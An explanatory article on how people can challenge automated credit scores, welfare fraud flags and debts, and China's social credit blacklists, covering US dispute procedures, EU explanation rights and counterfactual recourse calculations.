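# Challenging automated scores: recourse in credit, welfare and China's social credit system

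## What scoring systems decide and the steps for undoing a decision

An automated scoring system is software that turns records about a person into a score, rank, flag or debt that an institution acts on. Lenders use these systems to decide who gets a loan and at what price, and welfare agencies use them to pick claimants for investigation or to calculate what a claimant owes. In China, courts and agencies keep public records that can bar a person from certain services. A flag is a signal that someone should look into a case, but it may lead to an adverse decision, meaning a refusal, cut, debt, penalty or worse terms. Recourse means the ways an affected person can get a decision explained, reversed, remedied or lifted. Some of these systems use machine learning, but many use fixed rules or points tables that a clerk could work through by hand, and people can find those just as hard to challenge.

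Rebecca Sheppard, an accountant in Colorado, spent nearly a year trying to remove a false entry from her credit report, a $240,000 student loan that belonged to her ex-husband (ProPublica, 2026). The entry cut her credit score by about 85 points and threatened her plan to buy a more accessible home for herself and her disabled father. She twice disputed the debt with Equifax, Experian and TransUnion, the three largest US credit bureaus, which compile credit files and sell reports on them. In June 2025 she complained to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency that forwards complaints to companies and requires a response. All three bureaus answered that they had verified the debt as hers, and none addressed her documents. In December she tried again by certified mail, enclosing a letter from the loan's account manager confirming that she was not responsible for it.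 TransUnion replied with a postcard saying it believed the dispute had not come from her.

Sheppard sued all three companies in January 2026. TransUnion settled shortly after the story came out in March. In May, ProPublica reported that the case was still pending against Equifax and Experian, which deny the allegations. The procedure for getting the record changed failed Sheppard even though she untangles other people's finances for a living and had written proof. Nothing in the reporting points to a fault in the scoring formula, which processed the false record as it would have a true one.

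### Credit files, welfare systems and Chinese social credit

A credit file lists a person's loans, balances and payment history, which lenders, debt collectors and other "furnishers" report to credit bureaus. According to the CFPB's *What is a credit score?*, a credit score is a prediction of credit behavior, such as the likelihood of repaying on time, which companies calculate from the file with a formula called a scoring model. Scoring models are statistical and fitted to the records of past borrowers, although a lender may add a simple rule, such as a minimum score. Lenders use scores to approve applications and to set interest rates and credit limits, and landlords and insurers use them too. According to CFPB guidance, a person's score can vary with the lender and with the bureau that compiled the file, so an error that one bureau has fixed can still lower the score that a lender buys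 from another bureau.

Welfare agencies use software both to choose whom to investigate and to calculate entitlements or debts. Until 2021, the Dutch city of Rotterdam chose whom to investigate with a machine-learning model that ranked benefit recipients by estimated risk. Other agencies use fixed rules, such as comparing declared earnings with payroll data. Australia's Robodebt scheme calculated debts without a learned model, by averaging a person's annual income across fortnights. When software flags someone for investigation, a caseworker still has to make a decision, and the claimant may contest the caseworker's finding without ever hearing of the flag. A calculated debt is already a decision when the person receives it.

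China's social credit system is a loose collection of public records, blacklists and local experiments, with no single national score for every citizen. Much of it concerns companies. Agencies publish administrative penalties and similar records, many of them on a government website called Credit China. The best-known blacklist is the Supreme People's Court's list of people who have failed to comply with a court judgment, typically by not paying a debt they could pay. People on the list cannot buy plane tickets or seats on high-speed trains. Some cities have also tested points systems. Rongcheng, in Shandong province, started each resident at 1,000 points and added or deducted points according to a table. All of these measures apply rules rather than statistical predictions, so people are listed or lose points when they meet a set condition. The central bank's file of loans and repayments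 is a separate system, closer to an American credit bureau.

### Three things that "recourse" can mean

Contestation means claiming that a decision or record is wrong and asking for it to be changed, through a dispute, objection, complaint or appeal. It is often unclear whether a person may contest the data, the way the algorithm ran, or the decision to use an algorithm at all, as Pursuit (2021), the University of Melbourne's research magazine, pointed out. Sheppard tried to contest the data, while a Robodebt claimant could accept every figure on file and still object to the averaging.

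Algorithmic recourse assumes instead that the output is right, and asks what the person would have to change to get a different one. The usual answer is a counterfactual explanation, which states how the output would differ if some input were different. For example, the lender would have approved the loan if your income had been $5,000 higher. For Sheppard, an accurate answer of this kind might have been to pay off the $240,000 loan.

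Credit restoration, often translated as "credit repair", is a Chinese procedure for people whose bad record is accurate. They correct the conduct, for instance by paying the fine, and ask the authority to stop displaying the record or to end its effects. In the United States, by contrast, a "credit repair company" is a business paid to dispute negative items on people's credit reports.

In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) express the difference between contestation and algorithmic recourse in notation that also shows where a statistical decision can go wrong. In lending, let *y* be 1 if an applicant would repay and 0 if not. The lender cannot observe *y*, so it wants to lend whenever *p(x)*, the true probability of repayment given features *x* such as income and existing debts, is above some threshold *τ*. But it has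 neither *p* nor *x*, only a fitted model *p̂* and the features on file, *x̃*, so it lends when *p̂(x̃)* > *τ*. A refusal is "normatively" contestable if the applicant would have repaid, and "epistemically" contestable if *p(x)* was above *τ*.

Sheppard's case involved wrong feature values, a gap between *x̃* and *x*. Freiesleben and colleagues count these as one of three kinds of evidence that should reverse a decision. The second is predictive multiplicity, where equally well-supported models disagree about the same person. The third is evidence that the model didn't consider and that would overturn the result. In their framework, decisions are judged by the institution's own aims and threshold, and the question of whether those are acceptable is deliberately left aside. The framework therefore works well for credit scoring but is a poor fit for Robodebt, where the dispute was over the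 rule itself.

Advice on how to get a better decision may not help someone challenge the original one. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) describes algorithmic recourse as cooperative, because the person accepts the decision as sound, and contestation as adversarial, because the person suspects an error that the institution may prefer to keep quiet. A rejected job applicant can act on being told that one more internship would have earned an interview. To contest the rejection, the applicant might instead need to know that a white applicant with the same CV would have got an interview, which nobody can act on by changing themselves. An institution that explains its refusals only with tips for improvement therefore withholds the information people need to contest them.

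This is partly why a system can offer plenty of one kind of recourse and almost none of another. American law has given people a right to dispute errors in their credit files since 1970, and lenders must state the main reasons for a refusal, which works as a rough form of algorithmic recourse. But there is little restoration, because an accurate late payment can generally stay on a report for seven years, even if the borrower has caught up. Welfare claimants can usually appeal against a cut or a debt, but an agency has an obvious motive not to tell them how to avoid a fraud flag, since the same advice would help people who are cheating. In China, restoration fits the purpose of the records, which is to change conduct, and a points table shows residents what earns points. Someone whose record is false needs a separate objection procedure instead, because restoration is for records that are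 accurate.

### Why people should be able to contest at all

Huang and Grote define contestability narrowly, as the provision of information that a person can use as a basis for demanding that a decision be revoked. The information must show a serious enough possibility of error to trigger a review, but it need not prove the error. Moreira, Palatkina and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI Systems Must Be Contestable*, define contestability more broadly, as a property of the whole system that lets affected people challenge and influence both present outcomes and future decision-making. On their account, it also lets an organization find blind spots by studying the pattern of challenges, and makes clear who is responsible.

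Huang and Grote defend the narrow version by arguing that the information needed to justify a model for a whole population is not what one person needs to fight one decision. This reasoning is sound for designing explanations but leaves out too much for judging an institution. They assume, for simplicity, a fully automated decision, which a welfare flag is not, and they leave it to the affected person to detect the error. *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* (2025) argues that the burden of proof should instead fall on the operator. In *Challenging the Machine* (2024), Landau, Dempsey and colleagues add that the opportunity to challenge a government decision has to suit the capacities and circumstances of the people who will use it, which matters a great deal in welfare.

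The best-known legal argument for a right to contest automated decisions is *The Right to Contest AI* (Kaminski and Urban, 2021). American proposals at the time focused on regulating whole systems before they caused harm. Kaminski and Urban wanted an individual right as well, modeled on due process, the constitutional principle that the state must give people notice and a hearing before it takes something from them. The US Supreme Court applied this principle to welfare in *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), requiring a hearing before a state cuts off a recipient's payments. The European Union's data protection law gives people a right to contest certain automated decisions, including those made by private companies.

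The most obvious reason to let people challenge a decision is accuracy, since the person often knows something the file does not contain. A second reason is respect. *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI*, which deals with courts, distinguishes the instrumental value of contestation in correcting errors from its intrinsic value in respecting a litigant's dignity. The third reason is power. A post on the legal blog Verfassungsblog describes a shared worry that AI decision-making escapes the traditional checks and balances, and calls for transparency rules designed to support contestation.

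These reasons can support different procedures. If accuracy were all that mattered, a regulator might do better to audit a sample of files every year and fix the errors it found, without hearing from anyone. Respecting the person means answering the argument she made, and Sheppard did not get such an answer. Checking the institution's power requires someone outside it who can examine what it does.

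Kaminski and Urban also sort contestation schemes along two axes that are useful for comparing countries. The first is whether a scheme sets out details in advance, such as deadlines and required notices, or only declares a right and leaves the details for later. The second is whether it provides only a procedure or also gives people substantive rights on which they could win a challenge. American credit disputes have a statutory deadline, normally 30 days, while the European provision grants a right to contest without saying how a challenge should run.

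### The steps of a challenge

Lyons and colleagues proposed a procedure in 2021, which *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* summarizes: a decision, notice of it, notice that the person can contest it, an explanation, a way to start a challenge, and a review. It ends where the review begins. People who want a decision undone also care about what follows, so it makes sense to divide a challenge into these steps:

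1. **Learning of the decision.** The person has to find out that an institution decided something and that a score, flag or record played a part.
2. **Getting reasons.** These must be specific enough to show what to dispute. Pursuit recounts how Houston teachers who faced dismissal over an algorithmic performance score could not learn how it worked, because the company that built it claimed trade secrets.
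3. **Filing.** There has to be a channel that accepts the challenge, with workable deadlines and proof of identity. Sheppard's certified letter to TransUnion got no further than this.
4. **Review.** Someone examines the evidence and has the authority to change the outcome. *Technological Due Process*, an early law review article on automated government decisions, warned that hearing officers tend to presume a computer system infallible.
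5. **Remedy.** The institution corrects the record and, where it can, undoes the consequences. Deleting a false debt does not bring back a house that someone else has bought in the meantime.
6. **Correction of the system.** The institution finds the cause and puts right everyone else it affected.

A failure at an early step makes even good later steps useless. The last step matters most when individuals can't see the fault. For three weeks in 2022, a coding error at Equifax caused the company to send lenders inaccurate scores, according to Law360's *Equifax Agrees To $100M Deal To End Credit Score Error Suit*. A consumer could have checked every line of her credit report and found nothing to dispute, because the mistake was in the score. The claimants' lawyers say the error affected about 4 million people, in DiCello Levitt's *Landmark $100 Million Settlement Reached in Equifax Credit Score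 Misreporting Class Action* (2026). A judge gave the settlement preliminary approval in August 2026, four years after the error.

Institutions that publish figures on challenges usually publish either the contestation rate, which is the share of adverse decisions that people challenge, or the reversal rate, which is the share of decided challenges that succeed. An auditor would most like to know the correction rate, the share of all wrong decisions that someone eventually puts right, but it can rarely be observed directly because nobody has a list of the wrong decisions that went unchallenged. Independent checks can supply part of the answer. A June 2026 brief from the National Consumer Law Center, an American advocacy group, cites a Federal Trade Commission study in which one consumer in five had a verified error in a credit report and one in twenty had a serious one (NCLC (2026)). That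 gives some idea of how much there is to correct, but not of how much the bureaus do correct. In the bureaus' own tallies, a case like Sheppard's would look like a string of rejected disputes, the same as those of someone trying to shed a debt she really owed.

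## Finding out that a score was used and getting the reasons

Rebecca Sheppard could see the false loan on her credit report and knew which companies were reporting it. Many people who lose out because of a score never learn that much. How much an institution must tell them depends on where the data came from and, in Europe, on how far the decision was automated.

### What American lenders have to tell applicants

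Two federal laws require American lenders to explain a refusal. One of them, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), a 1974 law against discrimination in lending, covers the lender's reasons. Under Regulation B, which implements the act, a lender normally has 30 days from a completed application to send its decision. If it refuses, it must state its reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. This letter is called an adverse action notice, and lenders also send one when they close an account or change its terms, according to American Banker's *CFPB issues guidance on credit denials that use artificial intelligence*. The reasons must be specific, be the principal ones, and "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", according to the rule as quoted in Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB Calls for Increased Specificity and Accuracy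 on Reasons for Credit Denials* (2023).

Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA), if a credit report contributed to the refusal, the lender must name the company that supplied it and tell the applicant that she can get a free copy and dispute errors. The lender must also disclose the credit score it used and the main factors that lowered that score. Applicants have weaker rights over data that didn't come from a reporting company. PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) gives the example of a borrower whose lender looked at her rental history. If a reporting company compiled that history, the lender must name the company, but if it came directly from a landlord, the FCRA only lets her ask what kind of information it was.

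People offered credit on worse terms are told less than people who are refused it. Regulation B does not treat it as an adverse action when an applicant accepts a counteroffer, such as a loan at a higher rate than she asked for. The FCRA entitles her at most to a shorter notice about her credit report or score, which does not include the lender's reasons.

The reasons in a notice usually start as reason codes, short standard phrases that software attaches to a score, such as "balances too high relative to credit limits". With a points table, the software compares the applicant's points on each factor with a benchmark and reports the largest shortfalls. The official commentary on Regulation B accepts the average points of applicants who just passed as one benchmark, and suggests that more than four reasons are unlikely to help the applicant. In a machine-learning model the factors interact,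 so developers have to estimate how much each one contributed, and two reasonable methods can rank them differently.

Lenders often fail to meet even the simpler duties. Federal Reserve examiners said in July 2025 that they frequently found reasons that were not specific enough and late notices for incomplete applications, according to Today's General Counsel's *Federal Reserve Highlights Fair Credit Reporting Act Compliance Pitfalls* (2025).

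### The withdrawn guidance on complex algorithms

The CFPB twice explained how these duties apply to machine learning. In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022–03* (2022), it took the position that a lender using complex algorithms for credit decisions cannot excuse a vague notice by claiming that its model is too opaque to explain. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) told lenders not to rely on the checklist of sample reasons in Regulation B if none of them accurately described the real one. DS News gives an example from that guidance in which a lender cuts a credit limit because of someone's spending. The lender would probably have to describe the spending that counted against the borrower, since "purchasing history" is too general.

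In May 2025 the CFPB withdrew both circulars along with 65 other guidance documents. In its Federal Register notice (2025), the bureau said it wanted to reduce compliance burdens and confine its enforcement to what statutes require, and that the withdrawal was "not necessarily final". It criticized the legal reasoning in some of its older guidance but did not argue that either circular had misread the law.

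The circulars only interpreted Regulation B, which still requires lenders to give specific and accurate reasons. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) lists three changes in the latest revision, in force since July 2026, and none of them alters that requirement. The most important removes the "effects test", under which a lending practice could be unlawful because of its unequal results. So a lender with a machine-learning model must still explain its decisions, but has less reason to expect a CFPB examiner to check. Other banking regulators, state attorneys general and applicants can still bring cases.

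Applicants and lenders will also find it harder to look up the bureau's past guidance. The CFPB's page for the 2023 circular now shows only a notice that the content is archived. Ncontracts' *July 2026 Regulatory Update* (2026) reports that the bureau began removing thousands of other pages in May 2026 but kept the regulations and the examination manual online. Liput's *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices* (2026) reports that a new "Circular 2026-03" restores the old position on complex algorithms. Its number and content are so close to those of the withdrawn 2022 circular that nobody should cite it without first finding the circular itself.

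A notice can comply fully with the law without revealing what kind of software produced the refusal. In August 2026, NCLC (2026) encouraged a House committee to consider changing the law so that consumers learn when a company used an AI model for an adverse action.

### Welfare claimants and people on Chinese blacklists

Welfare claimants usually learn of an investigation or a debt, but not of the flag that prompted it. They may first receive a letter asking for bank statements or a summons to an interview. If the caseworker then cuts the benefit, the agency has to explain the cut. *Goldberg v. Kelly*, for example, requires American agencies to give recipients notice detailing the reasons before ending payments. But the notice will give a reason such as undeclared income rather than the flag, because the flag is not itself a legal ground for the cut.

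If an agency doesn't tell claimants that software flagged them, people flagged wrongly go through an investigation that ends without an adverse decision, so they have nothing to appeal. They also can't ask whether the software picked them for their age or neighborhood, because they don't know it picked them. The agency can point out that a caseworker checked the facts, which is a fair answer when the claimant really had undeclared income, since it makes no difference to that finding whether software or an anonymous tip started the inquiry. European governments may limit data protection rights by law for purposes such as preventing fraud, although a Dutch court struck down the law behind the SyRI fraud-detection system in 2020, partly because the system's workings were too secret.

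A claimant with a calculated debt knows about the decision because the agency is demanding money, but can't tell from the total how the software calculated it. People who received Robodebt demands needed to see the earnings the system had assumed for each fortnight so they could compare them with their payslips.

In China, the court or agency generally has to warn people before blacklisting them and name the obligation they have failed to meet. Because people are blacklisted for meeting a set condition, this warning gives them most of the explanation they need. Someone who misses the warning may find out that she is blacklisted when she tries to buy a train ticket.

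### The European right to an explanation

In the European Union, a person's right to reasons comes mainly from data protection law. Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets her ask any organization for a copy of the data it holds about her. If a decision is fully automated, she can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". Since the SCHUFA ruling of 2023, a credit score can count as such a decision if a lender relies heavily on it.

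Much of what is known about that phrase comes from *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a ruling by the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court. A mobile phone company had refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman identified only as CK, after an automated assessment by the scoring company Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the scoring company to explain the logic of the assessment. Dun & Bradstreet had sent CK a score, which suggested, contrary to the assessment, that her credit standing was very good. It had also told her that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and it argued that trade secrecy excused it from sending more.

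CK won a final court order in October 2019, but the company sent her nothing further. The Vienna court enforcing the order appointed an expert, who said that CK needed the data used, the mathematical formula, her value on each factor, and the ranges of data that received the same value. The expert also wanted the company to give her a list of the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information. The Vienna court asked the CJEU whether the GDPR required all of this.

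The CJEU recognized a right to an explanation, because people cannot contest a decision without understanding the reasons for it. The company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data in a concise and intelligible form, even if its system is complex. A complicated formula or a detailed account of every step would not meet this standard, since most people could use neither. The court suggested that, for a credit profile, it might be enough to tell the person how far a change in her data would have led to a different result.

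The judges also saw that CK's problem was a possible mismatch between profiles, not missing detail. If the company had used one profile to refuse her and sent her another, she was entitled to the profile it had used and to an explanation of why the two differed. They treated the accuracy of the underlying data separately because the ordinary right to a copy covers it.

The CJEU rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access wherever it would expose a trade secret. A company that claims secrecy must hand the material to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in each case and decides how much the person may see. This is better than letting the company judge its own claim, but CK may have to trust an official to do the checking. The process is also slow. More than five years after CK won her order, the Vienna court was still working out how to enforce it.

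Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation even when a decision is not fully automated. It applies when an organization bases a decision on the output of a high-risk AI system, and the decision has legal or similarly serious effects that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. High-risk uses include judging whether someone is creditworthy and deciding whether to grant, cut or reclaim public benefits. A separate duty requires organizations to tell people that they are subject to such a system, which would address cases where someone is flagged without being told.

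However, the act's definition of AI excludes software that only carries out rules written by people, so a points table or an averaging formula like Robodebt's probably would not count. It is also debatable whether a model that only picks claimants for investigation counts as evaluating their eligibility. Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, so a fully automated credit refusal would normally still fall under the GDPR.

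### Calculating the cheapest way to a different result

The CJEU's suggestion about changes in the data describes a counterfactual explanation, an idea that Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell brought into the debate over the GDPR in 2017. Algorithmic recourse turns it into an optimization problem. Given a person's features *x*, a scoring function *f* and a pass mark *τ*, find the changed features *x′* that

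minimize cost(*x*, *x′*) subject to *f(x′)* ≥ *τ* and *x′* being feasible for that person.

Suppose a lender scores applicants with the formula *f(x)* = 400 + 4*x₁* − 10*x₂*, where *x₁* is annual income and *x₂* is credit card debt, both in thousands of dollars. The pass mark is 540. An applicant who earns $45,000 and owes $8,000 scores 400 + 180 − 80 = 500, which is 40 points short. Suppose also that each extra $1,000 of income takes 5 units of effort and each $1,000 of debt repaid takes 3.

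| Change | New score | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Earn $10,000 more | 540 | 50 |
| Repay $4,000 | 540 | 12 |
| Repay $3,000 and earn $2,500 more | 540 | 21.5 |

Repaying $4,000 takes the least effort. When the score and the effort are both linear, dividing each feature's weight by the effort of changing it by one unit gives the points gained per unit of effort. This is 10/3, or about 3.3, for debt and 4/5, or 0.8, for income, so the applicant should put all her effort into repaying debt until she reaches a limit. If she can spare only $3,000 this year, the best plan is the one in the last row. For more complicated models, software has to search for the best plan.

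The advice depends on the choice of cost function. If the lender applied the same unit costs to the square of each change, the function would penalize large changes disproportionately, and the lowest-cost plan would be to repay about $3,650 and earn about $880 more.

The same applicant's reason codes could name a different factor. Suppose people who just pass earn $60,000 and owe $10,000 on average, which gives 540 points. Compared with them, she loses 60 points on income and gains 20 on debt. An accurate adverse action notice would therefore give low income as the reason, although the easiest way for her to get the loan is to pay off debt. Both statements are correct, but neither would help her check whether the lender had her income right.

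### When the advice doesn't work

A search for changes that would get an applicant approved may recommend that she become younger or have opened her first account ten years ago, unless its designers list the features that can't change or can change in only one direction. With those limits, the search may find no solution, which means that nothing she can do would get her approved. In 2019 Berk Ustun, Alexander Spangher and Yang Liu made this a test for linear models, which an auditor can use to see how many rejected applicants are in that position and who they are. It is harder to account for how difficult a change would be, because one person can save $4,000 in a month and another can't save it at all, and the lender rarely knows which is true of an applicant.

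The calculation also treats features as independent, when in real life they change together. Suppose our applicant takes a better job that pays $10,000 more, but has to put $2,000 of car repairs on her card to get to work. She gains 40 points for income and loses 20 for debt, and with 520 points the lender refuses her again. Amir-Hossein Karimi, Bernhard Schölkopf and Isabel Valera argued in 2021 that recourse should therefore recommend actions and use a causal model to trace their effects. That is sound in principle, but most lenders don't have such a model.

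Advice can also go out of date. Suppose the applicant spends a year repaying $4,000, during which the lender refits its model on newer data to *f(x)* = 385 + 4*x₁* − 8*x₂*. She now scores 385 + 180 − 32 = 533 and fails, even though she did what the lender told her. Lenders could add a safety margin to their advice or promise to honor it for a fixed period, but an American adverse action notice does not bind them to approve someone who fixes the problem it names.

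None of this helps if the data are wrong. If $5,000 of the applicant's recorded debt belongs to someone else, her true score is 400 + 180 − 30 = 550 and she should have received the loan, but the optimizer would still recommend that she repay $4,000.

### Whether access to evidence matters more than explanation

In American practice and in the CJEU's suggestion, the institution decides which changes to tell people about. Stewart (2026) argues in *Beyond Explanation* that people should be able to choose the changes themselves. Someone who received an adverse decision could submit up to 50 variations of her own data to a test version of the system, running the same model used in her case. If two inputs that should count as equivalent produced sufficiently different results, she would have grounds for an appeal, and the organization would have to justify the difference. For instance, an older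 job applicant might find that changing only her graduation year turns a rejection into an acceptance.

This is still a proposal, and whoever builds a system could cheat by making it behave better when it detects a test. Stewart suggests unannounced checks by regulators and penalties like those for rigged emissions tests. Open testing of fraud detection systems would help fraudsters, so only licensed representatives would get access to them.

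The case for it rests partly on a survey of 168 legal cases about algorithmic decisions between 2012 and 2025, in fields that include credit, welfare, employment and policing. Stewart searched legal databases, regulators' enforcement actions, journalism and advocacy groups' case lists. He coded what evidence the challengers had obtained and whether they had won. A win meant a judgment, an injunction, a regulator's formal finding or a settlement of at least $50,000. Of the 120 cases that had ended, challengers with full or partial access to evidence won 101 of 109, and those without it won 1 of 11. That one win was a 2021 California dispute over unemployment benefits, in which public outcry and pressure from legislators reversed mass lockouts from accounts.

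The quality of the explanation seemed to make no difference. Among challengers with access to evidence, about 94% won whether the organization had explained its decision in detail or not at all. All four challengers who had a detailed explanation but no access to evidence lost.

Stewart says the gap between 9% and 93% almost certainly reflects selection, since lawyers turn down cases they can't prove, and a strong case may both persuade a judge to order disclosure and win on its merits. The figures therefore don't show how much access itself improves a person's chances. The coding adds to the problem because, in borderline cases, he recorded partial access if the challengers could make a specific, testable claim about the system, and none if their claims stayed general. To some extent, "access" may just mean having a good case. He did all the coding himself, and when he repeated it for 50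 cases two weeks later, he got the same answer on access in 47. This shows that he was consistent, but not that someone else would agree.

The survey is also a poor guide to how someone with a letter fares when acting alone. In 85 of the 120 finished cases, the challenger was a government agency or a well-funded public interest group, and all of them had evidence. Stewart says he may have missed some cases, including administrative appeals, which most welfare claimants would use. The four losses despite good explanations are too few to prove anything, but they fit the argument that a person needs something she can check.

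### Explanations for the people who help claimants

Welfare claimants often depend on someone else to read the letter for them. In *Humans-in-the-Contestability-Loop*, Schmude, Pahr and colleagues (2026) worked with social counselors to design an interface for understanding and contesting the output of a welfare fraud detection system. They studied what information the counselors needed, turned those needs into requirements, and then built and evaluated interfaces, from rough sketches to more finished versions.

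The counselors prioritized information about the procedure and interactive tools for exploring the model's predictions. This partly supports Stewart's idea of letting people test a system, at least through a representative. The counselors also wanted explanations to be short, easy to understand, and considerate of how a client might feel on reading about a suspicion of fraud. Explanations could help counselors spot grounds for a challenge and discuss them with the client, and conversational ones let counselors ask follow-up questions, but human intervention remained crucial.

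This was a qualitative design study, so it can show what counselors find useful but not whether they would win more cases. Counselors can explore a prediction only if the agency has admitted that there was one, and most claimants never reach that point.

### Signs of a notice that cannot support a challenge

An auditor can spot many useless notices without ever seeing the model:

- The reason only restates the result, as in "your score was below our minimum". Regulation B itself calls this kind of statement insufficient.
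- The notice names a factor but not the value on file. An applicant who reads "insufficient income" has no way of knowing that someone typed $4,500 instead of $45,000.
- There is no source for the data, so she doesn't know who could correct it.
- The same few reasons appear on almost every refusal, whatever the applicants' files look like. This suggests that staff or software are picking the nearest item on a checklist.
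- A welfare debt comes as a single total, without the periods, earnings and rates behind it.
- The explanation doesn't fit the outcome, like the good score that Dun & Bradstreet sent to CK.
- The only content is advice on how to do better next time.
- The deadline for a challenge is missing, or it runs out before the person could get hold of her file.

A practical check is to give experienced advisers a sample of notices and the affected people's own papers, but nothing from inside the system, and count how often the advisers can name a specific fact to dispute.

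## Disputing a credit report

If an applicant finds a mistake in her credit report, the FCRA lets her dispute the entry for free. The credit bureau must then conduct a "reasonable reinvestigation" to find out whether the entry is wrong, and either record its current status or delete it. Equifax handles about 765,000 disputes a month and Experian more than a million, so they automate most of the process.

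The CFPB's *Consent Order* (2025), a January 2025 settlement with Equifax, gives the fullest public description of the process. Equifax agreed to it without admitting or denying the findings, and no court has tested them. The CFPB traced each step closely but gave few rates. Many findings concern "some" disputes or "numerous instances", so they are better evidence of how information gets lost than of how many files stayed wrong.

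Suppose a woman settled a $3,000 credit card debt for $1,800. She has a letter in which the lender agreed to write off the rest, but Equifax and Experian both still report that she owes $1,200.

### Choosing a reason from a list

A consumer can file a dispute by mail, by phone or on each bureau's website. Online, she picks a reason from a list, and the bureau converts it into a numeric code for the lender. The CFPB found that the reasons on Equifax's website corresponded to less than a quarter of the codes available to the company, and that the site gave people too little help choosing a reason.

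The CFPB's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief, Redress, Disgorgement, and Civil Money Penalties* (2025), which opened the agency's lawsuit against Experian, covers her situation. According to the CFPB, Experian offers no option for a settled account on its website and tells people who settled to choose "Account paid in full". Experian then converts that choice into a code meaning that the consumer disputes the account's status, such as whether it is in collections. The industry has a separate code for settled accounts, but Experian allegedly never uses it for online disputes, so the lender can't tell from the code that her dispute is about a settlement.

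If a consumer disputes by phone or letter, an employee chooses the code. The CFPB found that Equifax's procedures steered employees toward a few common, generic codes. Experian employees allegedly used "Claims inaccurate information. Did not provide specific dispute." for people who had given specifics, and marked disputes as "Claims account closed" when the report already showed the account as closed, which left the lender with nothing to change.

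The form also has room for a short written description. Equifax didn't tell online users what to put there, so they rarely wrote anything. The CFPB called some of the descriptions that reached lenders "cryptic or garbled".

Experian replied in court that no law requires it to offer consumers the detailed codes its staff use, or to run a dispute website at all. It also said it designed the site to be easy to understand. A menu of every code would confuse many people, but one more option for settled accounts would hardly have made the site harder to use.

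### What happened to the documents

The woman's best evidence is the settlement letter. The FCRA requires a bureau to consider all relevant information a consumer sends and to pass it on to the furnisher that supplied the entry. The CFPB found that Equifax's employees did not review most of the documents people submitted online, contrary to company policy.

A dispute could still fail after an employee opened the consumer's letter. Equifax would change some entries based on a document alone, without asking the furnisher, but it accepted only a narrow range of documents. The document generally had to show the consumer's name, address and full account number and, depending on the source, features such as the furnisher's letterhead. Companies often print only part of an account number in their letters, and Equifax rejected otherwise reliable documents for that reason. It did not publish these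 criteria or tell people why their evidence had failed. A consumer who got no result therefore couldn't tell whether Equifax had considered her letter, rejected its format or never opened it.

### The one-page form and the two-digit reply

Equifax and three other credit reporting companies own e-OSCAR, the web platform through which bureaus and furnishers exchange disputes. For most disputes about loans and debts, the bureau fills in an Automated Credit Dispute Verification form, or ACDV. This one-page form identifies the consumer, shows the account as the bureau currently reports it, and includes one or two dispute codes and any short description. The bureau is supposed to attach the consumer's documents. The CFPB says the ACDV is typically the only communication between the bureau and the furnisher during a reinvestigation.

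The furnisher checks its records and returns the form with a two-digit code for whether the entry is accurate, needs changing or should be deleted. It cannot add what it checked or why it reached its answer. If the woman's lender never entered the settlement in its database, a clerk comparing the form with the database will find $1,200 owing in both. The clerk can honestly confirm the entry, because both figures come from the same faulty record. Someone would have to read the letter to see the problem.

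The CFPB found that Equifax accepted the furnisher's answer without any review in the "vast majority" of disputes. It did not compare the answer with the consumer's documents, and its automated rules for catching illogical answers missed some. It also had no way to account for a furnisher's record, so it would have trusted a debt collector that confirmed every entry as much as a careful bank. The three bureaus may have "verified" Rebecca Sheppard's ex-husband's student loan as hers in much the same way.

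Credit bureaus do not send every dispute to a furnisher. The US House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis (2022) obtained figures from the three bureaus for 2019 to 2021. Equifax sent furnishers 61% to 62% of the disputes it processed, Experian 54% to 57%, and TransUnion 80% to 82%. The CFPB later described the disputes that Equifax handled internally as "a limited number", which is hard to reconcile with the roughly 38% that did not go to furnishers. An examiner would want a breakdown of those disputes.

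Equifax handled bankruptcy disputes differently, through a company that searches public records. Before February 2023, it generally did not send that company the consumer's papers, and it accepted the search result without further checks. Its policies did not provide for staff to check PACER, the federal courts' inexpensive online records, even when a consumer had sent evidence that contradicted the search. The court, rather than the furnisher, holds the facts in these disputes, and anyone can look them up.

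### Deadlines and the result letter

After receiving a dispute, the bureau has five business days to notify the furnisher and 30 days to finish its investigation. It gets another 15 days if the consumer sends more relevant information during those 30 days. It then has five business days to send her the result, so without the extension she may wait about 37 days for an answer.

The CFPB found that Equifax sometimes missed these deadlines because of coding errors and staff shortages. Its software-generated result letters could also be hard to interpret. In some, Equifax told the consumer both that it had verified the disputed information as accurate and that it had deleted the item. The letters showed only the current entry, so consumers had to find their old reports to see what had changed. Between February 2022 and May 2023, Equifax told about 250,000 people that their reinvestigation was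 still in progress when it had already ended. In 2020 the company found that it had told about 50,000 people that their bankruptcy had been "discharged" when it had been "dismissed". A discharge releases someone from debts, whereas a dismissal ends the case and usually leaves the debts in place.

If the woman's lender confirms the $1,200, the letter she receives will say the information is accurate, and she will probably dispute it again. Equifax's policy was to presume a dispute frivolous if the consumer had already filed two about the same item within 90 days, unless she included new information. Someone who waits 37 days for each answer and files again at once will send her third dispute on about day 74, so the policy would apply even to her. The woman's settlement letter would not count as new if she had attached it to her first dispute, even if nobody had read it.

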